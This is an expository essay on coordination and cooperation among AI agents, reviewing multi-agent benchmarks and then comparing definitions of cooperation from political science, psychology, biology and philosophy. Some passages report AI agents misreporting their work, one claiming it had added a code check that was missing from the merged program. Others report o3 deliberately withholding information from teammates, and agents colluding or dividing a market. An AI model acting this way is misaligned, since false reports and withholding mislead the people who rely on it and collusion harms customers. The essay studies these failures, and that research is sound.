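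The experiment was small and the models are now old, but a more capable driver wouldn't necessarily do better. Pulling over to the right is as good as pulling over to the left, so the driver needs to know which rule the other driver has learned.

Researchers had already met this problem in games such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Programs can become very good at Hanabi through *self-play*, in which they train with copies of themselves and develop private conventions about what each hint means. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate training runs often produce incompatible conventions. Researchers therefore began to test *cross-play*, which pairs programs from different runs.

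Later training methods did well in both kinds of test in Hanabi, but other games remained difficult. In Overcooked V2, two cooks share a kitchen. On one kitchen layout, programs trained by self-play scored 172 with their training partner and 36 with partners from other training runs. On another layout, they scored 154 and −55.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They both gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off for free, but they have not agreed on what the light means. She can instead pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which leaves them with a certain gain of 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

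If Bob doesn't know what the light means, his guess earns nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall. But in one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used "on" for the cat after noting no real reason to prefer this meaning. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the "natural convention" was for "on" to mean the dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually chose to remove the wall.

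When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from 75%. It turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light. Leaving the wall in place might have been wise if it had used the light to signal the animal. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model did better in other games without communication. They scored above the Nash equilibrium baseline in most kinds of two-player game, especially when they had to choose matching actions, but larger teams were much less reliable.

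Hayler and colleagues improved the results in Cat & Dog by giving both agents the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. The principles didn't say what the light meant, but the agents then consistently removed the wall.

Newer models gave mixed results in this game. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. In the same month, Chirra and colleagues got much better results from new models by having them write programs to play each game, test them in self-play and revise them. They told the models to aim for programs that would work with independently written partners, but never let them practise with one.

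In one Overcooked layout, self-play agents scored 172 with their own partners and 36 with partners from other runs, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 198 and 191. In another layout, the self-play agents scored 154 and −55, and the programs scored 138 and 137. Programs written by models from different companies were also compatible. Some took on complementary roles, and others formed conventions during the game.

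Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement to general progress in language models, and they found that more capable models wrote better programs. But in earlier tests, models had to write their programs in one attempt, so some of the improvement probably came from being able to test and revise them. Either way, the agents had solved much of a problem that specialists had expected to require new algorithms.

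### When each agent has part of the answer

A shared convention isn't enough if the agents don't pool what they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts a method psychologists use to study human groups. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is almost up to the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two each know one fact about trouble on the way to East Town. Together these facts point to North Hill, but no agent can work that out alone, and the researchers don't tell them that their information differs.

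Across 65 tasks and 15 models, agents in groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse after discussion (38.5%) than people who had all the facts (60.4%).

The agents could reason well enough once they could see one another's facts. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 3.7%. Automatically adding each agent's facts to its first message raised this to 92.6%. Longer discussions did not have this effect. In a separate test on three tasks, accuracy peaked at 23% with 15 rounds of discussion and fell to 13% with 20. The agents tended to agree early on the option favoured by the information they all had, and then had little reason to look for more information.

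Even agents that know their information is incomplete can misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models by giving two copies of each model the same maze, with different squares hidden from each copy. The copies had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than when one copy saw both partial maps.

In one attempt, one copy of Grok 3 gave each square's row first, while the other gave the column first. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in both systems, so the difference went undetected. The copies then disagreed about whether there was a wall at (1, 2), and the first copy treated its own map as wrong.

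Starting with a stronger model and handing over to a weaker one closed much of the gap. This suggests that a good start helps a pair establish common ground, which the weaker model can then use.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended this test to 32 kinds of puzzle. Following Marschak, they measured how much is lost when a decision is divided between agents. They gave one copy of a model all the information, gave two copies half each, and subtracted the pair's score from the single copy's. The weakest of the 11 models lost about half their solo score. Stronger models lost less, but even the best did worse in pairs than alone.

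Pairs of agents that failed were more likely to have invented facts, not asked each other questions, or not combined their information. Often the second agent also accepted an answer without checking it. Instructing agents to avoid all four mistakes recovered about 38% of the loss.

No pair of agents can beat the best possible single agent with all the information, so some loss is expected. The puzzles don't show that dividing work is a mistake, especially where one agent can't have all the information. But the same models could usually solve the puzzles alone, so an inability to solve them doesn't explain the failures.

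Sun and colleagues found that more capable models coordinated better, while Li and colleagues found no reliable relationship. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues told the agents that each had only part of the puzzle. But telling agents this isn't always enough. When Li and colleagues warned GPT-4.1 that the agents had different information, its accuracy rose only to 37%.

### Writing software together

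Programmers face problems similar to those in the puzzles whenever two people change the same code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from real open-source software. In each task, two agents worked on separate computers, and each had to add a different feature. They could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's code. *CooperBench* then merged their work and counted it as a success only if both features passed their tests.

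Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half as often as a single agent that built both features. According to a later summary published by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, pairs often fail even when each agent can build its own feature alone.

These agents shared a task in a looser sense than the agents in the maze. The researchers judged them on both features but showed each agent only its own. An agent whose only goal was to get its own feature into the final program would still have had good reason to coordinate, since a failed merge would ruin both features.

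Messages took up to a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced clashes between edits but made no significant difference to how often the pair succeeded. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. They avoided overwriting each other, but the program didn't work.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26%, the agents failed to pass on information or answer questions. In one exchange, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished. Its partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged code.

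In a smaller test on 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

A newer model did better, particularly with more organisation. In May 2026 the project's report on GPT-5.5, CooperBench (2026), compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Two agents sharing code as equals | 51% |
| One agent building both features | 56% |
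| Two agents with a leader, a shared task list and shared notes | 61% |

The lead agent built one feature, combined it with the other agent's work and tested the result. When the agents worked as equals, neither was responsible for combining and testing the code. In 32% of tasks they submitted identical code, because they had copied each other's changes until only one feature was left.

Shared records also helped. In a trial of about 50 tasks, the organised team passed 62% with all its tools, 42% without the task list and 33% without the shared notes. But removing the formal procedure for using the records did not lower the pass rate.

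The January and May experiments used different software to run the agents, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement. The organised team did better but took longer, because the leader typically worked for another two minutes after its partner had finished. If the leader combined the features badly, the whole task failed.

### Larger teams and longer tasks

Whether a second agent helps depends partly on how well one agent does alone. In *TeamBench* (2026), which divides tasks between agents with separate roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher as a team than alone. Claude Opus 4.7, already strong alone, gained only 2.2 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4. In *MECoBench* (2026), where agents act in simulated physical environments, most models also did better with a partner. Teams that improve on a single agent could still be coordinating poorly, because they may fall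 well short of what their members could achieve together.

Longer tasks give agents more opportunities to waste effort. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested four models, and fewer than a third of even the best model's actions contributed to the team's success. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and they did much better at survival tasks than at tasks requiring close coordination.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a team of three Gemini agents that all claimed the same job in the first round and then did it in different ways. In another run, 45% of replies achieved nothing. One idle agent repeatedly offered to help and congratulated its teammate, and finally said it would "stand by and cheer them on".

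Teams of this kind can still do very difficult work. Chirra and colleagues cite a recent breakthrough by about 10,000 collaborating agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A team can tolerate a lot of duplicated work if only one of its approaches has to succeed, but in joint programming one bad edit can break the whole program.

### When agents don't help

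The agents in all these cases may have wanted the team to succeed but gone about it badly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests this explanation in an experiment where ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed other agents' pieces to complete their own tasks. A public list showed which agent had each piece. Sending information carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent had instructions to maximise the whole group's revenue.

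A simple program that always asked for what it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, o3-mini 50%, and o3 only 17%, although o3 is a more capable model than o3-mini.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of each exchange. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of the simple program's total, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. The researchers concluded that o3 was withholding information, although it gained nothing by doing so. The agents' written reasoning also contained deliberate decisions not to share. A small bonus for sending information improved the results of models that withheld it.

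The evidence is less clear for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary runs, but its total fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests automatically. The automatic requests, perhaps because of their number, seem to have changed its behaviour.

If o3 did choose to withhold information, its failure is more like one in Holmström's kind of team than in Marschak's, except that the agents lost nothing by helping. They had the same instructions but may not have had the same preferences. We can't tell which explanation is right from a low team score alone, and these researchers could begin to separate the explanations only because they controlled the exchange.

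### Will better communication solve the problem?

Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to reduce miscoordination because one agent can announce what it will do and the others can choose the actions that fit best. Like Whiff and Poof, agents with identical preferences have no reason to lie.

This would solve Cat & Dog, because Alice could say "cat". It would also solve the climbing game if the players knew the payoff table. Li and colleagues' results strongly support it, since GPT-4.1 went from almost always wrong to almost always right once all the facts were in the discussion.

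The agents already had an open channel but mostly didn't use it to share the important facts. In a real emergency, each agent might know thousands of facts, and sending them all would make the important ones hard to find. Li and colleagues tried a more practical method, in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong before anyone voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80%. Much of the improvement people hope to get from better communication may therefore come from better rules about when to speak and what to say.

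Even a clear message doesn't help if the other agent ignores it. If Khatua and colleagues' breakdown of failures holds more widely, poor communication is the main cause of only about a quarter of failures in joint programming. In the largest group, the partner received the information but didn't act on it. Better reasoning could fix this, and so could a leader who checks how the pieces fit together. To deal with broken promises, Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents send something their partner can check, such as the exact code they have agreed on.

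In *CoCoBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks for simulated robots, communication generally helped agents that planned separately, but it only partly made up for the lack of a single planner with all their observations. Coordination also became harder as teams grew.

Communication seems most likely to succeed when agents have time to talk, know roughly what their partners are missing and can check the result. Hammond and colleagues accept that it will help less when messages are too slow, too costly or would reveal private information. For example, two cars with an ambulance behind them have a few seconds to move. They could warn each other by radio only if their manufacturers had already agreed on what the signals mean.

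## What counts as cooperation?

Two drivers who pull over to the same side and let an ambulance through have coordinated, because their choices fit together. Whether they have also cooperated depends on the definition of cooperation.

An example helps compare the definitions. Adam and Eve live on opposite sides of a bare hill. Both want the hill to have as many trees as possible, and neither cares about anything else, including who plants them. Each side has room for 50 trees. Adam and Eve each fill their own side without knowing that the other exists. Their preferences are identical, and they have reached the outcome they both rank highest. Did they cooperate?

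### Harmony, cooperation and discord

By the standard definition in international relations, they did not cooperate. In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony and discord. Governments are in *harmony* when each one's policy, pursued without regard for the others, already helps the others reach their goals. Without harmony, the result is *discord* if no government tries to adjust its policies to the others' objectives. Each then sees the others' policies as obstacles and holds the others responsible. Governments cooperate when they adjust to what others want, or are likely to want, and their policies become more compatible as a result.

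Adam and Eve are in harmony because each one's planting serves the other's goal without any adjustment, so they don't need to cooperate. Keohane's own example of harmony is the idealised market of classical economics, in which people who pursue only their own gain serve everyone. Cooperation there is unnecessary and may even do harm, since some people may conspire to exploit the rest.

People with the same goal can still cooperate. Harmony depends on whether their policies fit together, and identical preferences don't guarantee that. Suppose Adam and Eve plant on the same slope, which has 100 plots, and each picks 50 at random without seeing the other's choices. Two seedlings in the same plot crowd each other out and die. On average, Adam and Eve will pick 25 of the same plots and lose 50 seedlings, leaving 50 trees, no more than either could have grown alone.

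Adam and Eve still want exactly the same thing, but each is now getting in the other's way. If Eve notices where Adam has planted and uses the other plots, all 100 trees survive. Keohane would count this as cooperation because he accepts one-sided adjustments made without negotiation. Whiff and Poof, who could do the most good by both pushing their buttons, also had room to cooperate even though they shared an aim.

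In world politics, goals usually conflict at least in part, even when friendly countries trade. Trade gives consumers cheaper goods and exporters larger markets, but imports hurt some industries. Governments often protect the industries with political influence, which shifts the costs abroad. Governments therefore have to negotiate to get the benefits of trade.

Keohane describes cooperation as a reaction to conflict or possible conflict. It requires neither goodwill nor equal power. He cites experiments, simulations and studies of international crises in which combining threats and punishments with promises and rewards often worked better than persuasion and good example alone.

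### Cooperation by accident

Keohane introduces policy coordination as a process of negotiation, but soon adds that it need not involve negotiation. Graefrath and Jahn, in *Conceptualizing Interstate Cooperation*, found that later scholars had split over this point, often without noticing. Some count any adjustment that benefits both sides as cooperation, while others require the governments to talk. Eric Grynaviski, who requires talks, denies that prisoners who "cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma are really cooperating, since they are in separate cells and can't make a plan.

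Graefrath and Jahn think the looser reading counts too many cases as cooperation. They imagine two countries with almost no environmental laws, each of which suffers from the other's pollution. Each government stops subsidising its factories and passes strict environmental laws to make its economy more competitive. Both countries benefit from the cleaner air and water, but neither government considered the other. Graefrath and Jahn call it implausible to describe this as cooperation. They would add an *intention constraint*, under which each state must at least intend not to obstruct the others' goals, though its reasons can be entirely selfish.

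The example is less damaging to Keohane than it first appears, because his main definition requires actors to adjust to other actors' preferences, and these two governments adjusted only to the world market. But he also counts a country as adjusting when it moves towards another's preferences "without regard for the effect of its action on the other state". By that standard, it is hard to say why the two polluters don't qualify.

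With the constraint added, Eve and Adam no longer count as cooperating on the shared slope. Graefrath and Jahn require each side to take the other into account. Eve took care not to obstruct Adam, but Adam didn't know she was there. If Adam also watches where Eve is planting and keeps out of her way, they cooperate.

Graefrath and Jahn then distinguish three types of cooperation between states:

| Type | How the states coordinate | Whose goals they pursue | Example |
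|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Tacitly, each anticipating the other | Their own | The United States and the Soviet Union hold back from deploying anti-satellite weapons, without a treaty |
| Thin | By communicating and bargaining | Their own | The two countries negotiate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 |
| Thick | By communicating and deciding together | A shared goal | Britain and the United States plan the war against Nazi Germany through a joint military command |

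States share a goal in this sense only if they form it together and pursue it as a group, which may not advance any of their separate goals. Matching preferences are not enough. Adam and Eve want exactly the same thing but have no shared goal of this kind.

It can be hard to tell thin cooperation from thick. After Napoleon's defeat, five great powers managed European security together in an arrangement called the Concert of Europe. Many balance-of-power theorists think each power was pursuing its own ends, which happened to overlap. Others, including Graefrath and Jahn, think the powers intended to govern Europe jointly. Both sides accept that the powers coordinated explicitly, so the dispute is about what their leaders intended.

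The table has no row for states that pursue a shared goal tacitly. Graefrath and Jahn consider this logically possible but unlikely, because states would have to discuss what the goal was. Tacit pursuit of a shared goal is easier to imagine between two people. For example, team reasoners who both choose High in Hi-Lo pursue a common objective as a group without communicating.

### Linked goals and shared rewards

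Other definitions apply to a situation before anyone in it has acted. In *The Effects of Cooperation and Competition upon Group Process* (1948), the psychologist Morton Deutsch called a situation cooperative if people's goals are *promotively interdependent*, meaning that each person can reach their own goal, to some degree, only if all the others can reach theirs. In a competitive situation, one person reaching their goal prevents the others, to some degree, from reaching theirs.

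People in a cooperative situation don't have to want the same thing. If two people share a rowing boat, one may want to fish from the far shore and the other to visit a friend there, but neither will arrive unless both do. When people have the same agent-neutral goal, as Adam and Eve do, their goals are linked automatically, because whatever achieves the goal for one achieves it for the other.

Deutsch distinguishes this objective link from people's awareness of it. In a footnote, he says that someone who is in a cooperative relation to others but doesn't perceive it is not cooperative. The planters on opposite sides of the hill are therefore in a cooperative situation but are not cooperative.

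This left Deutsch with the empirical question of how people behave when their goals are linked. He expected them to notice the link if the situation was simple enough. He also expected them to let one person's work stand in for another's, to like actions that helped the group, and to be more open to one another's influence. Deutsch was explicit that he needed psychological assumptions beyond the definition to derive these predictions.

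To test these predictions, he divided psychology students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into ten groups of five, which met for three hours a week over six weeks. After the first meeting, he paired groups that had discussed a problem about equally well and tossed a coin to decide which group in each pair would be cooperative. In the cooperative groups, all five members would get the same grade, based on how their group compared with four others. In the competitive groups, members would get different grades, based on how much each contributed compared with the other four. Every group worked on the same kinds of puzzles and discussed the same kinds of human relations problems.

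Members of the cooperative groups coordinated more, divided up the work and understood one another better. They were friendlier, and they produced better work in less time. Members of the competitive groups more often blocked or attacked one another and defended themselves. But Deutsch found no significant difference in how interested the students were or how much they learned. Some of the differences between the groups were smaller on the puzzles, because a student could solve much of a puzzle alone, and they tended to be larger in the discussions.

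The experiment was small, with only five groups of each kind, and the cooperative groups were also competing with one another. It still gives some support to the idea that linking people's goals changes how they treat each other. The students probably began with similar goals, each wanting a good grade, and Deutsch changed the rule that connected one student's grade to another's.

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, who train several programs to act in a shared environment, usually define cooperation without reference to behaviour. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that a task in this field is cooperative if the agents share rewards. If Adam and Eve were programs that each received one point for every tree on the hill, their task would be "fully cooperative" even if they trampled each other's seedlings or never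 planted anything. The climbing game was also fully cooperative, even though the learners missed the best outcome.

The label is useful to engineers because it describes the problem they have set, but the field doesn't use it consistently. Carichon and colleagues classify settings with a common objective as "collaborative", and use "cooperative" for settings where agents work together but have individual goals that may conflict. *Cooperation as a Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) collects further variants. In 1993, Tan called agents cooperative if they shared information or what they had learned. The planters on opposite sides of the hill did neither. Huhns and Stephens treated cooperation as coordination among agents who are not antagonists, and used "negotiation" for coordination among competitive or self-interested ones. Under that scheme, most of Keohane's examples of cooperation would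 be negotiation.

### Benefits that natural selection favours

Biologists need a definition of cooperation that works for organisms without intentions. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) define it as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Without the second condition, an elephant would be cooperating with the beetle that feeds on its dung, and they don't find it useful to call the elephant cooperative. They measure benefits by how many offspring an individual has over its lifetime.

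West and colleagues give the example of two species of bacteria that each feed on the other's waste. Both benefit, but they aren't cooperating if each would produce the same waste anyway. But if the first species evolves to produce more waste because this helps the second, which then produces more of what the first one eats, West and colleagues would call the extra production cooperation.

The elephant and the governments that cleaned up their factories both help others only as a by-product. Graefrath and Jahn exclude the governments by asking what they intended, and West and colleagues exclude the elephant by asking why the behaviour evolved or persists. But these tests can give opposite results. For example, two genetically identical bacteria might each release a substance that breaks down food for both. Since the two cells carry the same genes, selection can favour this behaviour partly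 because it feeds the neighbour. If it does, the bacteria are cooperating by West and colleagues' test, even though neither responds to the other. They fail Graefrath and Jahn's test because bacteria don't intend anything.

This is about the closest biological case to the two planters, who also succeed without noticing each other. Keohane would say the planters had no need to cooperate, while the bacteria count as cooperating because of their evolutionary history.

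### Acting together

Philosophers who study joint action set a much higher standard. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, imagines two people who share an intention to travel to Boston together, and describes it using five conditions:

- Each intends that they travel there together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car.
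- Each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to each other along the way. This fails if one insists on flying and the other on taking the train.
- Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, only as long as the other does.
- All of this is out in the open between them.

The two travellers don't need identical preferences. One may be going to see a sister and the other to hear a concert. But each must intend the joint trip, and that gives them a reason to help each other. If one can't manage the luggage, the other has to help or risk failing to do what they both intended. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) explains that Bratman listed this commitment to mutual support as a separate feature in an earlier account of "shared cooperative activity".

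Bratman offers the five conditions as sufficient but not necessary for acting together, so people who don't meet them may still be acting together in some other way. But he says that adjusting to each other isn't enough. In an example he takes from Margaret Gilbert, strangers on a crowded sidewalk watch one another closely and avoid colliding, yet they aren't walking together. Adam and Eve would be like these strangers if they silently avoided each other's plots, though Keohane would say they were cooperating, as would Graefrath and Jahn.

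Raimo Tuomela's theory allows for both views. *Cooperation and Trust in Group Context*, by Tuomela and Tuomela, distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. In the *I-mode*, people adjust their own goals to other people's goals and actions in a way that benefits everyone, and each thinks "I will achieve my goal by cooperating with you". In the *we-mode*, people think "We will achieve our goal" and act as a group, which has authority over what each member does.

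Tuomela (2011), in *Cooperation as Joint Action*, calls the case between these the *pro-group I-mode*. The participants share a goal, but each pursues it as a private person and keeps full control over their own actions. Someone who picks up litter for the good of the neighbourhood, but would resent being told which street to clean, might be in this position. So sharing a goal is not enough for the we-mode, even when people know about it and act on it.

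### Rivals who cooperate

Cooperation can also occur without a common goal. Suppose that Charles V and Francis I both come to fear that their war will destroy Milan, and they negotiate a truce that spares the city. Each still wants to rule it himself. Here is how the definitions apply to the two kings and to the planters on opposite sides of the hill:

| Definition | Do the planters cooperate? | Do the kings cooperate? |
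|---|---|---|
| Keohane | No, they are in harmony | Yes |
| Graefrath and Jahn | No, neither considers the other | Yes, thinly |
| Deutsch | Their situation is cooperative, but they are not | In part: their goals are linked over the city's survival and opposed over its ruler |
| Shared reward | Yes | No |
| Bratman | They don't meet his conditions | Yes, if each intends that they keep the truce together |
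| Tuomela | No | Yes, in the I-mode |

West and colleagues' definition doesn't settle either case, because it depends on natural selection and not on what people want.

Identical preferences are enough for cooperation only under the shared-reward definition, provided that the rewards capture everything the agents care about. Deutsch's definition comes close, but it describes the situation rather than what people do in it. If someone in machine learning says that agents with the same objective are cooperative, this may be true by definition, and it gives no reason to expect the agents to succeed or even to notice each other. If Keohane said the same thing, he would be predicting that the agents will adjust to each other when their actions would otherwise clash. Evidence from Hi-Lo or from teams of AI agents could count against his prediction, but not against the shared-reward definition.

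### Does the word mislead people about AI?

Nandi and Eliott worry that people make two mistakes. People first see AI agents whose actions fit together and assume that the agents are cooperating. Then, because people associate cooperation with morality, they assume that the agents have good values.

Their first example is a team of robots harvesting a field. The robots look cooperative, but they may only be following fixed routes that keep them out of one another's way, which Nandi and Eliott would call coordination. The second example is self-driving cars at a four-way stop, which could either follow traffic rules or work out between them who should yield. The third is a program that plays Prisoner's Dilemmas by a simple rule. Researchers say it "cooperates", but the word may only be the name of a move.

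The examples show that two experts could describe the same machines differently, but not that either would be mistaken. If the robots share a reward, they are fully cooperative in the technical sense. They also avoid collisions only because an engineer foresaw the problem and adjusted their routes, so much of what Keohane means by cooperation may have happened at the design stage. Nandi and Eliott can't say which description is correct, because they deliberately offer no definitions of their own. The shifting vocabulary in Carichon and colleagues' paper is better evidence of confusion than any of the three examples.

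Nandi and Eliott have less support for the second mistake. They cite research in which the choice of terms affected how people judged algorithmic systems, and a study of 60 societies which suggests that people widely see cooperative behaviour as morally good. These findings make the worry plausible, but none of their examples includes anyone who trusted a machine because a researcher had called it cooperative. A simple experiment could test this by describing the same robots as "cooperating" to one group and "coordinating" to another, then asking both groups how much they would trust the robots.

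Cooperation under any of these definitions does not imply good values. Bratman points out that people can act together to torture someone. Sellers who agree to raise their prices adjust to one another for mutual benefit, at their customers' expense. Carichon and colleagues cite studies in which AI agents colluded or divided up a market, sometimes without any explicit agreement.

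## Can shared goals be measured separately from success?

When a team of AI agents fails, its designers need to know whether the agents had different goals or shared a goal but were bad at achieving it. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, try to measure these two causes separately. In a *delegation game*, several principals each hand all their decisions to their own agent, and the agents then interact. For example, two passengers might each let their own self-driving car choose the route.

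The passengers and the cars have their own payoffs for every outcome, and these may differ. A car may serve its passenger badly, or the two cars may work badly together. Either problem can come from *alignment*, which is how similar the preferences are, or from *capability*, which is how well the agents act on them. This gives four measures:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | How similar are its preferences to its principal's? | How close does it come to the best result it could get, given what the others do? |
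| **All the agents** | How similar are their preferences to one another's? | How much of the available joint benefit do they obtain? |

Alignment depends only on the payoffs, and capability depends on how the agents play.

### Putting preferences on one scale

We can't compare two sets of payoffs by subtracting one from the other. If we double an agent's payoffs and add 100, then 3, 6, 2 and 0 become 106, 112, 104 and 100, but the agent still makes the same choices, even between gambles.

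Sourbut and colleagues therefore *normalise* the payoffs first. In their experiments, they subtract the agent's average payoff from each of its payoffs, then divide the results by their Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. This norm is the agent's *magnitude*, *m*. Two agents with the same preferences always end up with the same normalised payoffs.

*Individual alignment* is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's normalised payoffs and its principal's. It ranges from 0 for exactly opposite preferences (distance 2) to 1 for identical preferences (distance 0).

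For *collective alignment*, the comparison is with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total payoff. We add up all the agents' payoffs, after subtracting each agent's average, and divide by the sum of their magnitudes. If *W* is the result and *u*ᵢ is agent *i*'s normalised payoffs, then:

collective alignment = 1 − Σᵢ (*m*ᵢ / Σⱼ *m*ⱼ) × distance(*W*, *u*ᵢ)

An agent with a larger magnitude counts for more in this average.

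*Individual capability* measures how well an agent responds to the others' choices. If Eve's choice leaves Adam with possible payoffs from 2 to 10 and he gets 8, he scores 0.75.

*Collective capability* measures how far the agents get from the worst Nash equilibrium (scored 0) towards the highest average payoff available (scored 1). The starting point is lower if the agents also make individual mistakes. In Hi-Lo, Adam and Eve have a collective alignment of 1 because their payoffs are identical. The worst equilibrium, in which they choose at random, gives them ⅔ each, and the best outcome gives them 2 each. If they both choose Low and get 1 each, they have covered a quarter of the distance, so their collective capability is only 0.25 even though they share a goal completely.

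### Two cars and two routes

In the example from Sourbut and colleagues, each car chooses between Route A, an autobahn worth 6 to it, and Route B, a beachfront road worth 2. If both choose the same route, congestion costs each of them 3 on Route A or 2 on Route B:

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Route A is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the average payoff is 3. If they took different routes, the average would be 4. The *ideal* average is 6, which would require both cars to get their favourite outcomes at the same time.

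The cars "want the same thing" in that each wants Route A to itself, but their preferences are only symmetric. Here is the calculation of their collective alignment:

| | Both take A | Only car 1 takes A | Only car 2 takes A | Both take B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car 1's payoff** | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| **Minus its average, 2.75** | 0.25 | 3.25 | −0.75 | −2.75 |
| **Divided by its magnitude, 4.33** | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.64 |
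| **Car 2's normalised payoff** | 0.06 | −0.17 | 0.75 | −0.64 |
| ***W*, for the group** | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.64 |

Each car differs from *W* by 0.46 in the two middle columns and not at all in the others. Its distance from *W* is therefore √(0.46² + 0.46²), or about 0.65, and collective alignment is about 0.35. Two agents with uncorrelated payoffs of equal magnitude would score 0.29, only slightly less than the cars.

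The passengers have different preferences. Passenger 1 likes the beachfront, and gets a payoff of 4 if only car 2 takes Route A, 2 if both cars take it, and 3 otherwise. Passenger 2 gets 6 if only car 2 takes Route A, 0 if both cars take Route B, and 3 otherwise. By the same method, car 1's alignment with its passenger is 0.24 and car 2's is 0.90.

Both passengers would most like car 1 to take Route B and car 2 to take Route A. That would give them 4 and 6, but both cars take Route A, so they get 2 and 3. Although the passengers agree about the best outcome, their own collective alignment is only 0.63, because they disagree about the other outcomes. Passenger 1's worst outcome is both cars on Route A, and passenger 2's is both on Route B.

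### Nearly identical preferences can lead to nearly the worst result

Sourbut and colleagues prove that collective alignment is 1 only if the agents have identical preferences, including over gambles. In that case, the best available average equals the ideal one. They also prove that the four measures can vary independently, meaning that whatever values three of them have, there is a game for each possible value of the fourth from 0 to 1.

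High alignment therefore can't guarantee success, and one of their proofs uses the Traveller's Dilemma to show how bad the outcome can be. In a common version of the game, an airline loses two identical suitcases with different owners. It asks each owner to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, and pays both the lower claim. If the claims differ, it also gives the lower claimant a $2 bonus and fines the other $2.

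If both claim $100, they get $100 each. But either could get $101 by claiming $99, and the other could then do better by claiming $98. The same reasoning applies at every step down to $2, which is the only equilibrium.

The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than $4, and their collective alignment is 0.92. Yet in equilibrium they get $2 each instead of $100. A traveller's payoff can range from $0 to $101, so this $98 loss is 97% of the range. If the airline accepts claims up to $1,000, alignment rises to 0.99 and the loss rises to 99.7% of the range.

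When players have identical preferences, the best outcome is always an equilibrium. This guarantee can disappear when preferences differ even slightly, because a small gain can be enough to make a player switch actions, while collective alignment depends on all the payoffs in the table.

Small mistakes can be just as harmful. Sourbut and colleagues describe a game in which perfectly capable agents reach the ideal result, but agents that fall slightly short of their best responses can end up close to the worst one.

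### How much can the principals lose?

The main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best available. The limit rises when agents' preferences differ from their principals', when agents make individual mistakes, and when they fail to work together. It can also rise when the agents give the principals the wrong relative weights.

Passengers can end up with a lower total payoff than they could have had, even when each car is perfectly aligned with its passenger and the cars cooperate perfectly. Suppose one plan benefits only passenger 1, who gains 3, and another benefits only passenger 2, who gains 2. Each car has its own passenger's preferences, but car 2's payoffs are twice as large as its passenger's. If the cars maximise their own total, they will choose the second plan, which is worth 4 to them, over the first, which is worth 3. The passengers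 then get a total of 2 instead of 3.

A separate result gives an upper bound on the gap between the best available average and the ideal one. The bound depends only on collective alignment and the agents' magnitudes. For the two cars, the bound is 4.33 × 0.65, or about 2.8, and the actual gap is 2.

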